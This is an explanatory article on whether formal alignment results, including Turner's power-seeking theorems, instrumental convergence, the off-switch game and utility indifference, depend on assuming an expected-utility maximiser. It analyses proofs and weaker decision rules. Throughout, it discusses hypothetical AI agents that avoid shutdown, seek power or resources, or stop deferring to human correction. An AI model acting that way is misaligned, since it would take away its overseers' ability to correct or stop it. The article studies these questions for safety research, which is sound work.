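# Which formal alignment results depend on assuming a utility-maximising agent

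## What a utility-maximising agent is, and which results assume one

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Some of it consists of theorems and small mathematical models of idealised agents, which people cite when they argue about whether an advanced AI would resist shutdown, gather resources or defer to humans. Nearly all of these agents maximise expected utility, which means they have a fixed numerical measure of how good each outcome is and choose whatever does best by that measure on average. Real AI systems may not work that way, so it matters how much of each result depends on the assumption.

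### Utility, lotteries and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. Most real choices are choices between lotteries, since actions rarely guarantee their results. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability:

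EU(L) = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can measure how far apart the three are in this person's preferences by offering a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjusting the odds until the lottery seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, and we assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

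Now a travel agent offers a choice between Bangkok for certain and a ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Bangkok has a utility of 0.75, so a utility maximiser takes the ticket. If the chance of Cardiff were 70%, it would take Bangkok.

The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If the scale is changed so that Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok becomes 4. The ticket with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam is then worth 4.2, so the agent still prefers it to Bangkok. But stretching the scale unevenly can change the choice. If Bangkok alone is raised to 4.5, the three cities keep their order, but the agent now prefers Bangkok to the ticket. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine choices under risk.

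### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to weigh risks by this formula. Their theorem starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries, without assuming a utility function. If those preferences satisfy four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. If the preferences break any of the four conditions, no such function exists.

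Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. A person violates completeness if they have no view on whether two more people learning to read is better than, worse than or exactly as good as two more people living to sixty.

Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. A car buyer who judges each pair on whatever stands out might violate this axiom by preferring B to A for speed, C to B for safety, and A to C for looks. The usual defence of the axiom, known as the money pump argument, is that a trader could drain money from such a buyer.

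Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Someone who would refuse any chance of death, however small, for $10 violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they have this preference would probably still cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. The famous way of breaking it comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version a draw picks one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are these:

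| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because L₂ guarantees $2,400, while L₁ carries a small risk of nothing. Many of the same people prefer L₃ to L₄ because they will probably get nothing either way, so they choose the larger prize. But the two choices differ only in the last column, where both options within each choice pay the same. No utility function over amounts of money can produce this pair of preferences. With the utility of $0 set to zero, the preference for L₂ requires 0.34·u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33·u($2,500), and the preference for L₃ requires it to be smaller.

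The people in Allais's example may not be making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with infinite value, incomparable goods and imprecise probabilities. Each has prompted rival decision rules.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage gave a longer list of axioms that yields both a utility function and the agent's own probabilities, which better fits an agent that has to guess how the world works.

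### Repeated decisions: rewards and optimal policies

The holidaymaker chooses once, but AI researchers more often study agents that act repeatedly. Their standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after the agent acts. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with finitely many states and actions, in which a reward function assigns a number to each state.

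A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state. Its value is the expected discounted total,

V = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is the starting state and R the reward. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure.

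With the same rewards, a robot's optimal policy can change with its discount factor γ. Suppose the robot starts in a corridor that carries no reward. The left door leads to a room worth 1, where the robot can stay for only one step before it shuts down and earns nothing more. The right door leads to a room worth 0.3 per step forever. Going left has value γ, and going right has value 0.3γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.5 these values are 0.5 and 0.3, so the optimal policy goes left. At γ = 0.9 they are 0.9 and 2.7, so it goes right. The switch happens at γ = 0.7.

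An agent following an optimal policy is a utility maximiser. If the outcome is a robot's whole path and the utility is its discounted total reward, the optimal policy maximises expected utility. But not every utility function over paths can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states. For example, no sum of fixed per-room rewards can express the goal of passing through every room exactly once, unless the description of each state also records where the robot has already been. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts this among the limits of several theorems from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, because the theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards or was trained to do so.

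### Computing, behaving as if, and merely fitting

Calling something a utility maximiser can mean any of three things, and they differ enormously in strength.

Calling an agent utility-maximising can mean that it computes expected utility. A backgammon program can do this. For each legal move, it scores the positions that could follow each possible dice roll and averages the scores, weighted by probability. It then plays the move with the highest average. A programmer can confirm that the program does this by reading its code.

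Calling an agent utility-maximising can also mean that it behaves as if it were maximising utility. Whatever mechanism produces them, its choices, including those it would make in situations it has never met, match one fixed utility function over outcomes specified in advance. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem uses this sense, since it derives the utility function from preferences and puts no condition on the mechanism behind them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that philosophers usually take utilities to be psychologically real, while economists usually take them only to represent an agent's preferences, so the two can use the same formula but disagree about what it describes. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defends talk of goals in AI agents using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means describing and predicting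 a system by treating it as having beliefs and aims. Levine notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

Because the as-if claim is about behaviour, experiments can test it. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave language models questions built around the four axioms and found that the models violated them less often when they reasoned at length before answering. They then offered one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, choices between a sure sum and a gamble. Much as an agent maximising expected money would, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payout overtook the sure sum. But when the prompt asked the model to act out fear, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. The as-if claim requires one fixed utility function, and a function that fits the choices the model made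 without the fear prompt does not fit those it made with it.

Passing such tests would also be weak evidence of what an agent wants. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that a model could satisfy every axiom of subjective expected utility and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

On the weakest reading, an agent is utility-maximising if some utility function fits what it does. This is nearly always true, because the function can be built from the behaviour itself. Suppose a robot twitches left or right at random three times and happens to go left, right, right. It maximises a utility function that gives 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven possible histories. A similar function would fit any other sequence. If the world is also unpredictable, the function can give 1 to every complete history in which each action is the one the agent's policy prescribes, and 0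 to the rest. The agent then gets 1 whatever the world does, and no other policy can do better.

Coherence arguments hold that capable agents will come to have consistent preferences and so will maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* uses the example of a creature twitching on the ground to explain an objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. If every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, then learning that an agent maximises one rules out no behaviour. Coherence therefore does not logically require an agent to be directed at goals, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes.

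The trick works because the outcomes are whole histories, including the agent's actions. If outcomes are described more coarsely, the claim has content again. No utility function over dollars fits the choices of Allais's subjects, but one does fit if the outcomes distinguish "got nothing after turning down a sure $2,400" from plain "got nothing". Finer descriptions make it easier to find a utility function that fits. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that if outcomes are complete histories, the lotteries that follow from two different actions have no outcome in common, because each history records which action the agent took. Independence compares lotteries that share a component, so the agent never faces a choice that could show it breaking the axiom. A violation could appear only in its hypothetical preferences between lotteries over histories that no real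 action offers, so the weakest claim is nearly, but not completely, empty.

### The four families of results

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and colleagues, proves that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries. Those symmetries occur in many environments where an agent can shut down. The paper treats optimal policies as a reasonable stand-in for highly intelligent agents and leaves extending the results to real, trained systems for later work. People use the theorems to argue that the fear of power-seeking AI has a mathematical basis and does not come from attributing human motives to machines.

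Instrumental convergence is an older and less formal family of arguments that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means. Steve Omohundro proposed it in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012, with examples including self-preservation, acquiring resources and protecting one's current goals. Tarsney has since given a formal version for agents whose utility functions are drawn at random. Tarsney acknowledges that expected utility maximisation is a substantive assumption, but about how the agent pursues its goals rather than what they are. In arguments about catastrophic risk, instrumental convergence usually provides the first premise, that AI agents would seek power by default. The other two premises are that developers could not be confident of having trained this tendency out before deployment, and that a superhuman agent with it would be catastrophically dangerous.

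"The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, models a robot that is unsure what a human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The paper argues that designers should build machines that are uncertain about their objectives, since such machines can have a reason to leave the off switch working.

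Utility indifference addresses the same switch by adding a compensating term to the agent's utility function, so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. Stuart Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined it in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper on agents that accept correction from their makers. It comes up in arguments about whether a designer could remove a utility maximiser's motive for interfering with the button while leaving its other goals intact.

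## How to check whether a result needs the assumption

To check whether a theorem needs the assumption of a utility-maximising agent, we have to work through its proof again with a weaker assumption about the agent. We cannot tell from a theorem's list of assumptions which ones the proof relies on. For example, Turner and colleagues' theorems are about optimal policies, but we cannot tell from that alone whether an agent that settles for less than the best policy would behave differently.

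Economists routinely check whether a result needs a particular assumption, because their models contain many assumptions known to be false. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, 2010) describes the practice as deriving the same result from different assumptions to learn which ones matter. Philosophers usually trace the idea to the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that there is "always room for doubt" about whether a result depends on a model's essentials or on its simplifications (quoted in Harris, *Epistemic value of independent lies*).

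Kuorikoski and colleagues separate assumptions about the mechanism under study from assumptions that only make the mathematics manageable. A result that depends on one of the mathematical conveniences may be an artefact, but if it depends on part of the mechanism, the modeller has learned that this part matters. Expected utility maximisation could be either kind of assumption. Someone who thinks advanced AI will optimise hard for its goals will count it as part of the mechanism, while someone who assumes it because maxima are easy to work with is using it as a convenience. Showing that a theorem needs a maximiser therefore does not refute the theorem, but shifts the argument to whether real systems are maximisers.

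### The six steps

Step 1 is to write down the conclusion exactly, because people often prove one claim about power and then use another, as Thorstad (2024) finds in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. For example, Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if guaranteed to get away with it. The claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still.

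Step 2 is to split "utility maximiser" into its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and a rule for averaging. Alignment results need a finer division because they also depend on what the agent does with its ranking of options and how it behaves over time.

| Part | What it requires | An agent without it |
|---|---|---|
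| Choosing the best option | The agent takes a top-ranked option | Takes anything good enough |
| Averaging by probability | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so obeys independence | Gives extra weight to the worst outcomes |
| Completeness | The agent ranks any two options or finds them equally good | Has no view on some pairs |
| Utility over outcomes | The agent values what happens, not the actions that bring it about | Refuses to lie, whatever the results |
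| A fixed goal | One utility function applies throughout | Changes its aims when a prompt changes its mood |
| Correct updating | The agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence | Updates by rough approximation |

Some of these assumptions are more demanding than they look. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so even an AI with a lot of computing power would at best approximate it.

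Step 3 is to list separately the result's assumptions that have nothing to do with maximising. These usually include a distribution over the goals an agent might have, and assumptions about the environment and how humans behave. Without this list, it is easy to attribute a failure to maximising when another assumption is responsible. Neth shows, for instance, that the robot in the off-switch game can stop deferring to the human while still maximising expected utility, if it thinks the human's answers might be misleading.

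Step 4 is to find where the proof uses each part of the assumption. Choosing the best option appears as a maximum. Breaking a lottery's value into a weighted sum, or cancelling a component that two lotteries share, relies on averaging by probability. Going from "A is not better than B" to "B is at least as good as A" relies on completeness. The proof relies on utility over outcomes if it gives two different actions the same value because they lead to the same outcome, and on a fixed goal if it uses the same utility function at two different times. It relies on correct updating if it replaces the agent's probabilities with those conditional on some evidence.

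Step 5 is to replace one part with a weaker rule, leave the others alone, and see whether the argument still works. If we change two parts at once and the proof breaks, we can't tell which of them it needed. It helps to use a weaker rule with an adjustable setting that gives the maximiser at one end, because we can then see how far the rule can be weakened before the result fails. However, a result might hold without either one of two parts but fail without both, so passing every single-part test doesn't show that it holds for an agent that lacks several parts at once.

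Step 6 is to give a verdict on each part:

- A part is *needed* if there is a counterexample, meaning an agent that lacks only that part and for which the conclusion is false.
- A part is *replaceable* if the conclusion still follows from a specific weaker rule.
- A part is *unused* if the proof never touches it.

Sometimes the old proof breaks and nobody has found either a counterexample or a new proof. Then the question is open.

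### Weaker rules to put in its place

**Satisficing.** The economist Herbert Simon introduced this idea in the 1950s. A satisficer has a threshold t, and picks at random, with equal chances, among the options whose expected utility is at least t. If n options meet the threshold, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = 1/n if EU(c) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this version of satisficing to extend the shutdown theorems beyond optimal agents. A satisficer whose threshold equals the value of the best available option is a maximiser.

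**Boltzmann choice.** A Boltzmann chooser can pick any option, but is more likely to pick better ones:

P(c) = exp(EU(c)/T) / Σ exp(EU(d)/T),

where the sum runs over every available option d. The number T, or temperature, sets how random the choice is. As T approaches zero the agent almost always takes the best option, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost evenly.

**Quantilising.** Jessica Taylor proposed this rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to maximising. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a maximiser told to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as the things a human trader might do. It ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best fraction q of D, and draws at random from what is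 left:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and 0 for actions below it.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. If five trading strategies each have a 20% chance under D, a quantiliser with q = 0.4 picks one of the best two, with a 50% chance each. At q = 1 the agent imitates D, and as q approaches zero it takes the best action that D allows (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

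Ties at the cut-off need a rule too. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), splits the remaining probability among tied options in proportion to D, where earlier definitions broke ties arbitrarily. An arbitrary tie-break can favour an option just because of its place on a list, which matters for proofs that swap outcomes.

The appeal of quantilising is that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If one in a thousand draws from D would crash the market, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 crashes it at most once in a hundred, even if the crashes are hugely profitable. The same bound covers any hidden cost h(a) that the utility function leaves out. If h is never negative and averages k under D, then

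Σ Q(a)·h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·h(a)/q = k/q.

The inequality needs h to be non-negative. If the utility function leaves out large benefits as well as costs, the quantiliser might skip the actions that made D acceptable on average. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears in this case.

Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward was a poor proxy for the real aim. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard reinforcement learner leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, trained on human demonstrations, beat the reward-maximising agents on all three tasks. But only the strictest quantiliser on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations, and on the other two tasks quantilising did somewhat worse than imitation.

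It is unclear whether anyone will build advanced systems as quantilisers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how hard an agent optimises would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. In a discussion of risk-averse AIs on the Forethought newsletter, one of the proposal's authors said that training a quantiliser at all is an open problem. A quantiliser can still serve as a counterexample, but a verdict of "needed" matters more in practice if somebody might build the agent for which the theorem's conclusion fails.

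An agent that values each extra dollar less than the last will act cautiously, turning down some fair bets while still maximising expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility describes a different kind of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares someone who cannot tolerate more than one cup of coffee with someone who enjoys every cup equally but wants a guaranteed minimum. Both would take one cup over a coin flip between none and two, but expected utility theory has to describe them both as caring less about the second cup.

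Buchak's rule keeps the two reasons apart. Sort the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ. Start with the utility of the worst one, then add each improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(probability of xᵢ or better) × (u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)), for i from 2 to n.

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that happen only in lucky cases count for less. For the second coffee drinker, with a utility of 1 per cup, the coin flip is worth 0.5² × 2 = 0.5, so the drinker prefers the guaranteed cup, which is worth 1.

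The rule drops independence, so it can reproduce the choices in Allais's example. Let utility equal dollars and r(p) = p^1.3. In the first choice, the guaranteed $2,400 is worth 2,400 and the slightly risky alternative about 2,393. In the second, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth about 591.6 and the 34% chance of $2,400 about 590.4. The agent takes the guaranteed money in the first choice and the chance at the bigger prize in the second, as many people do.

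**Incomplete preferences.** An agent with incomplete preferences is easily mistaken for an indifferent one, since neither prefers one option to the other. Slightly improving one option distinguishes them. If you are exactly indifferent between pistachio and mint ice cream, adding chocolate chips to the mint should make you prefer it to pistachio. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, observes that you might prefer mint with chips to plain mint but still have no preference between pistachio and either of them. No single utility function fits this pattern, because pistachio's utility would have to equal two different numbers.

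A set of utility functions does fit it. The agent prefers A to B when every function in the set gives A the higher expected utility:

A ≻ B if and only if EU_u(A) > EU_u(B) for every u in the set.

Suppose one function scores pistachio 3, mint with chips 2 and mint 1, and another scores pistachio 1, mint with chips 3 and mint 2. Both rank mint with chips above mint, but the first ranks pistachio highest and the second ranks it lowest.

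A set of utility functions represents what the agent prefers, but doesn't determine what it does when it has no preference. Under one common rule, called maximality, the agent may choose an option unless it prefers another available one. A stricter rule allows only options that rank first under at least one of its utility functions. If one function ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, maximality permits B but the stricter rule does not. Other theorists assume the agent keeps what it already has. A result about incomplete preferences must therefore also specify the choice rule.

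Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. This definition works well for designing agents, but not for describing Boltzmann choosers. A Boltzmann chooser always has some chance of picking either option, so by this definition it has no preferences, even though a single utility function determines its choice probabilities.

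### A worked example: more options never hurt

We can apply all six steps to the simple claim that adding an option to an agent's menu never lowers the expected utility of what the agent chooses.

A maximiser never does worse when a new option x is added to its menu S. Everything in S is still available, so the maximum over S and x together is at least as high as the maximum over S. For example, an agent with an option worth 10 loses nothing when an option worth 4 is added, because it still chooses the one worth 10.

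Two of the assumptions have nothing to do with maximising. Considering the new option must take no time or other resources, and nobody else can react to the option being available. For example, robbers have more reason to threaten a shopkeeper who can open the safe.

Now replace the first part, choosing the best option. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 accepts both options, and so expects (10 + 4)/2 = 7. Other rules give other answers:

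| Rule | Expected utility with only the 10 | After adding the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 10 | 10 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Satisficer, threshold 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 10 | 9.99 |
| Boltzmann, T = 10 | 10 | 7.87 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.5, even base distribution | 10 | 10 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.8, even base distribution | 10 | 7.75 |

The satisficer with a threshold of 3 is a counterexample, so the result needs the assumption that the agent chooses the best option. The quantiliser with q = 0.5 does no worse in this case, but it can in others. If three options worth 4 are added instead of one, the top half of its menu is the 10 and a 4, so its expected value falls to 7. A weaker conclusion holds for satisficers. If an option on the old menu met the threshold, adding a new option never makes the agent choose one below it.

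Whether the result needs averaging by probability depends on how we worded the conclusion. Suppose a risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² has only one option, a coin flip between 10 and 0, which has an expected utility of 5 and a risk-weighted utility of 2.5. If the agent is also offered a certain 3, it accepts, and its expected utility falls from 5 to 3. The claim as stated therefore needs averaging by probability. But the agent is better off by its own measure, risk-weighted utility, which rises from 2.5 to 3. If the conclusion had been that extra options never leave an agent worse off by its own measure, the proof would work for any fixed score and wouldn't need averaging by probability.

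Completeness is similar. Suppose an agent follows maximality, meaning it never chooses an option it disprefers to another available one. One of its utility functions scores A at 10 and B at 4, and another scores A at 4 and B at 10. At first only A is available. When B is added, the agent flips a coin between them, so its expected utility by the first function drops from 10 to 7. But adding options can never leave it with something it disprefers to its earlier choice, because that choice is still available and maximality rules out anything dispreferred to it. Maximality can therefore replace completeness for that version of the conclusion.

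The proof also assumes that the option worth 10 keeps that value when the option worth 4 is added. It relies on a fixed goal and utility over outcomes for this. An advertisement can change what a shopper wants, and someone who cares about what they turned down may enjoy the same meal less after seeing a longer menu. Either effect could lower the value of the old option, so the proof needs both parts of the assumption, at least insofar as they keep the old values unchanged.

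The assumption that the agent updates correctly isn't used here, because the agent learns nothing. It becomes relevant if the agent can gather evidence before choosing. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser expect to do worse. His proof assumes the agent is certain that it will update correctly, and Neth uses this to question the off-switch game.

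### Usual mistakes

A result that has been proved only with the assumption may still hold without it, and overlooking this is the easiest mistake to make. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for optimal policies, so a reader could have concluded that the results didn't apply to satisficers. Turner and Tadepalli then proved a version that covers satisficers.

People can also read too much into a result that survives a change of agent. Kuorikoski and colleagues argue that deriving a result in several ways adds support only to the extent that the derivations do not share the same errors. Turner and Tadepalli point out that satisficers, Boltzmann choosers and quantilisers with a uniform base distribution all decide on the basis of expected utilities alone. A theorem that holds for all three has therefore passed only one kind of test, and may not hold for agents that don't average utilities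 by probability or that have incomplete preferences. Those agents need to be tested separately.

Another mistake is to read a count of goals as a probability. When Turner and Tadepalli write that "most" utility functions favour something, they are counting within an orbit, the set of versions you get by swapping a utility function's values among the outcomes. Suppose an agent can shut down or do one of two tasks, and these three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Four of the six possible orders put the 10 on a task, but the chance that the agent prefers a task is two-thirds only if all six are equally likely. If designers put the 10 on shutting down nine times out of ten, the chance is 10%, even though the count is still four out of six. Thorstad objects to the theorems on these grounds, since we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Designers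 may well find it hard to choose good goals, but showing that takes a separate argument.

Finally, people mistake a fitted utility function for a motive. *There are no coherence theorems* describes how authors move from the claim that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility to the suggestion that it will seem goal-directed, gather resources and resist shutdown. The satisficer shows the problem with this step. Suppose it takes the 10 when that is the only option, and happens to take the 4 when both are available. Like the twitching robot, it maximises a utility function built to fit whatever it did, and by that function the extra option left it no worse off, even though it got 4 when it could have had 10.

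## Theorems about optimal policies and shutdown

The claim that most goals would lead a capable agent to avoid shutdown rests largely on theorems by Turner and colleagues about optimal policies. They illustrate the theorems with an environment of eight states, which we can picture as a building. From the start, the agent can shut down permanently or enter a hall on the left or the right. Each hall leads to an upper and a lower room. On the right, the agent can stay in either room or move between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower room, but if it enters the upper room, it must go down to the lower room on the next step. It can never return to the start or to a hall.

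### Visit distributions

Turner and colleagues describe each thing the agent can do by its visit distribution, which records how much discounted time the agent will spend in each state:

f = E[e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + …]

Here e(s) is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state. At γ = 0.5, an agent that stays in the lower left room makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to it. If it starts there and alternates between the two left rooms, it makes 4/3 discounted visits to the lower room and 2/3 to the upper one. A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward times its discounted visits. The visit distributions contain no rewards, so they describe the agent's options whatever its goal is.

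After shutting down, the agent has only one visit distribution. From the lower left room it has two, and from the lower right room it has three, because it can stay, alternate, or move up and stay there. Alternating on the right is never the only best policy, since staying in the better room is always at least as good, so the proofs can ignore options like this.

### POWER

POWER measures how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals:

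POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average is over reward functions R drawn from some distribution, and V* is the value of the optimal policy for each one. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total of future rewards into a weighted average per step, so POWER does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

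Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.5. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, and this reward averages 0.5, so shutdown has a POWER of 0.50. In the lower right room, the agent can settle in whichever right-hand room has the higher reward. The higher of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER is 0.67. In the lower left room, the agent can get the higher of the two left-hand rewards on the next step and every second step after that. These steps have 2/3 of the total discounted weight, and on the other steps the agent gets the lower room's reward. Its POWER is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.61.

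These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. If we were certain that the agent's reward function rewarded only shutdown, shutdown would have the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a claim that would hold for every distribution.

### What "most" means

They got one by counting within orbits, which here come from swapping rewards among states. A distribution over reward functions has an orbit too. "Most" versions favour A over B if, in every orbit,

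number of versions where A is strictly ahead ≥ number of versions where B is strictly ahead.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which ties are abstentions. Suppose a reward function gives 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven, and the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The function has eight versions, one for each state that could carry the reward. Shutting down is better under the version that rewards shutdown, and carrying on is better under the four that reward being in one of the rooms. The other three reward being at the start or in a hall, where the agent spends at most one step, so they make no difference to its long-run average. The vote is therefore four to one for carrying on, with three abstentions.

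This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because a tie also satisfies it. To show that not every orbit is tied, Turner and colleagues prove under extra conditions that the reverse inequality fails, so at least one orbit has a strict majority. The comparisons are also pairwise, so the versions that give the lower right room more POWER than the lower left one need not be the same versions that give the lower left room more POWER than shutdown.

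### The theorems and their proof

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, available in the same state. It applies when the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′, meaning that we can swap pairs of states so that every visit distribution available after a′ becomes one available after a. If the agent can't return to that state after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER for most reward distributions. If the agent can also reach the states involved only by taking a or a′, then a is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. In the building, we can swap each state on the left with its counterpart on the right, so going right is better than going left for most reward functions.

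The proof is short. Let L(R) be the most the agent can earn by going left under reward function R, and G(R) the most it can earn by going right. Let φR be the reward function we get by swapping the rewards on the left with those on the right. If going left is better under R, then

G(φR) ≥ L(R) > G(R) ≥ L(φR).

The first inequality holds because anything the agent could do on the left has a copy on the right, and the copy earns the same after we swap the rewards. The last inequality holds for the same reason, since swapping twice gives back R. So every version that favours left has a partner that favours right, and no two versions share a partner. The swap doesn't change the reward for shutdown, so if going left beat shutting down under R, going right beats shutting down under φR.

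The pairing doesn't work in the other direction. Suppose the lower left room gives a reward of 3, the upper right room gives 4 and every other room gives 0, with γ = 0.5. The agent goes right and collects 4 on every step. After the swap, the upper left room gives 4 and the lower right room gives 3. The agent can now collect 4 on the left only every other step, for a weighted average of 2.67, so going right is still optimal.

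Exact symmetries like this are hard to find at every discount rate, so Turner and colleagues also prove results for agents that maximise average reward per step, which they treat as the case γ = 1. Only the long run matters for these agents, so Theorem 6.13 replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which give the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state. The theorem applies to two sets of these distributions, D and D′, when D contains a copy of D′ and the agent's other relevant long-run options share no states with those in D or D′. For most reward functions, ending up in D is then at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in D′.

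Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in another state, then for most reward functions, ending up outside the first state is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in it. With a third such state, the reverse no longer holds. The result implies that a robot would tend not to stay in a particular spot in a room, but not that it would avoid passing through. An agent can't pass through shutdown, however, so ending up elsewhere requires avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, if we treat "game over" as a permanent state, most reward functions favour not dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's scoring.

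The shutdown result depends on the agent not discounting the future. If the agent does discount, and one state of the building has a reward of −1 while the rest have 0, shutting down beats going left for two placements of the penalty (the left hall and the lower left room), and going left beats shutting down for only one (shutdown itself). Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover this comparison, because the agent can't stay in the hall, so nothing it does after going left is a copy of shutting down. This example contradicts Thorstad (2026), who presents the ranking of right over left over shutdown as holding at every discount rate in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Turner and colleagues leave the connection between average reward and discount rates just below 1 to future work.

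### What the proof needs from the agent

The assumption that the agent chooses the best option enters through the maximum, which appears in L, in G and in the optimal value V*. But the proof uses only the facts that adding options never lowers a maximum and that relabelling the states and their rewards together never changes it. This suggests that some other decision rules could replace maximising, and Turner (2022) extended the theorems to a wide range of them using retargetability.

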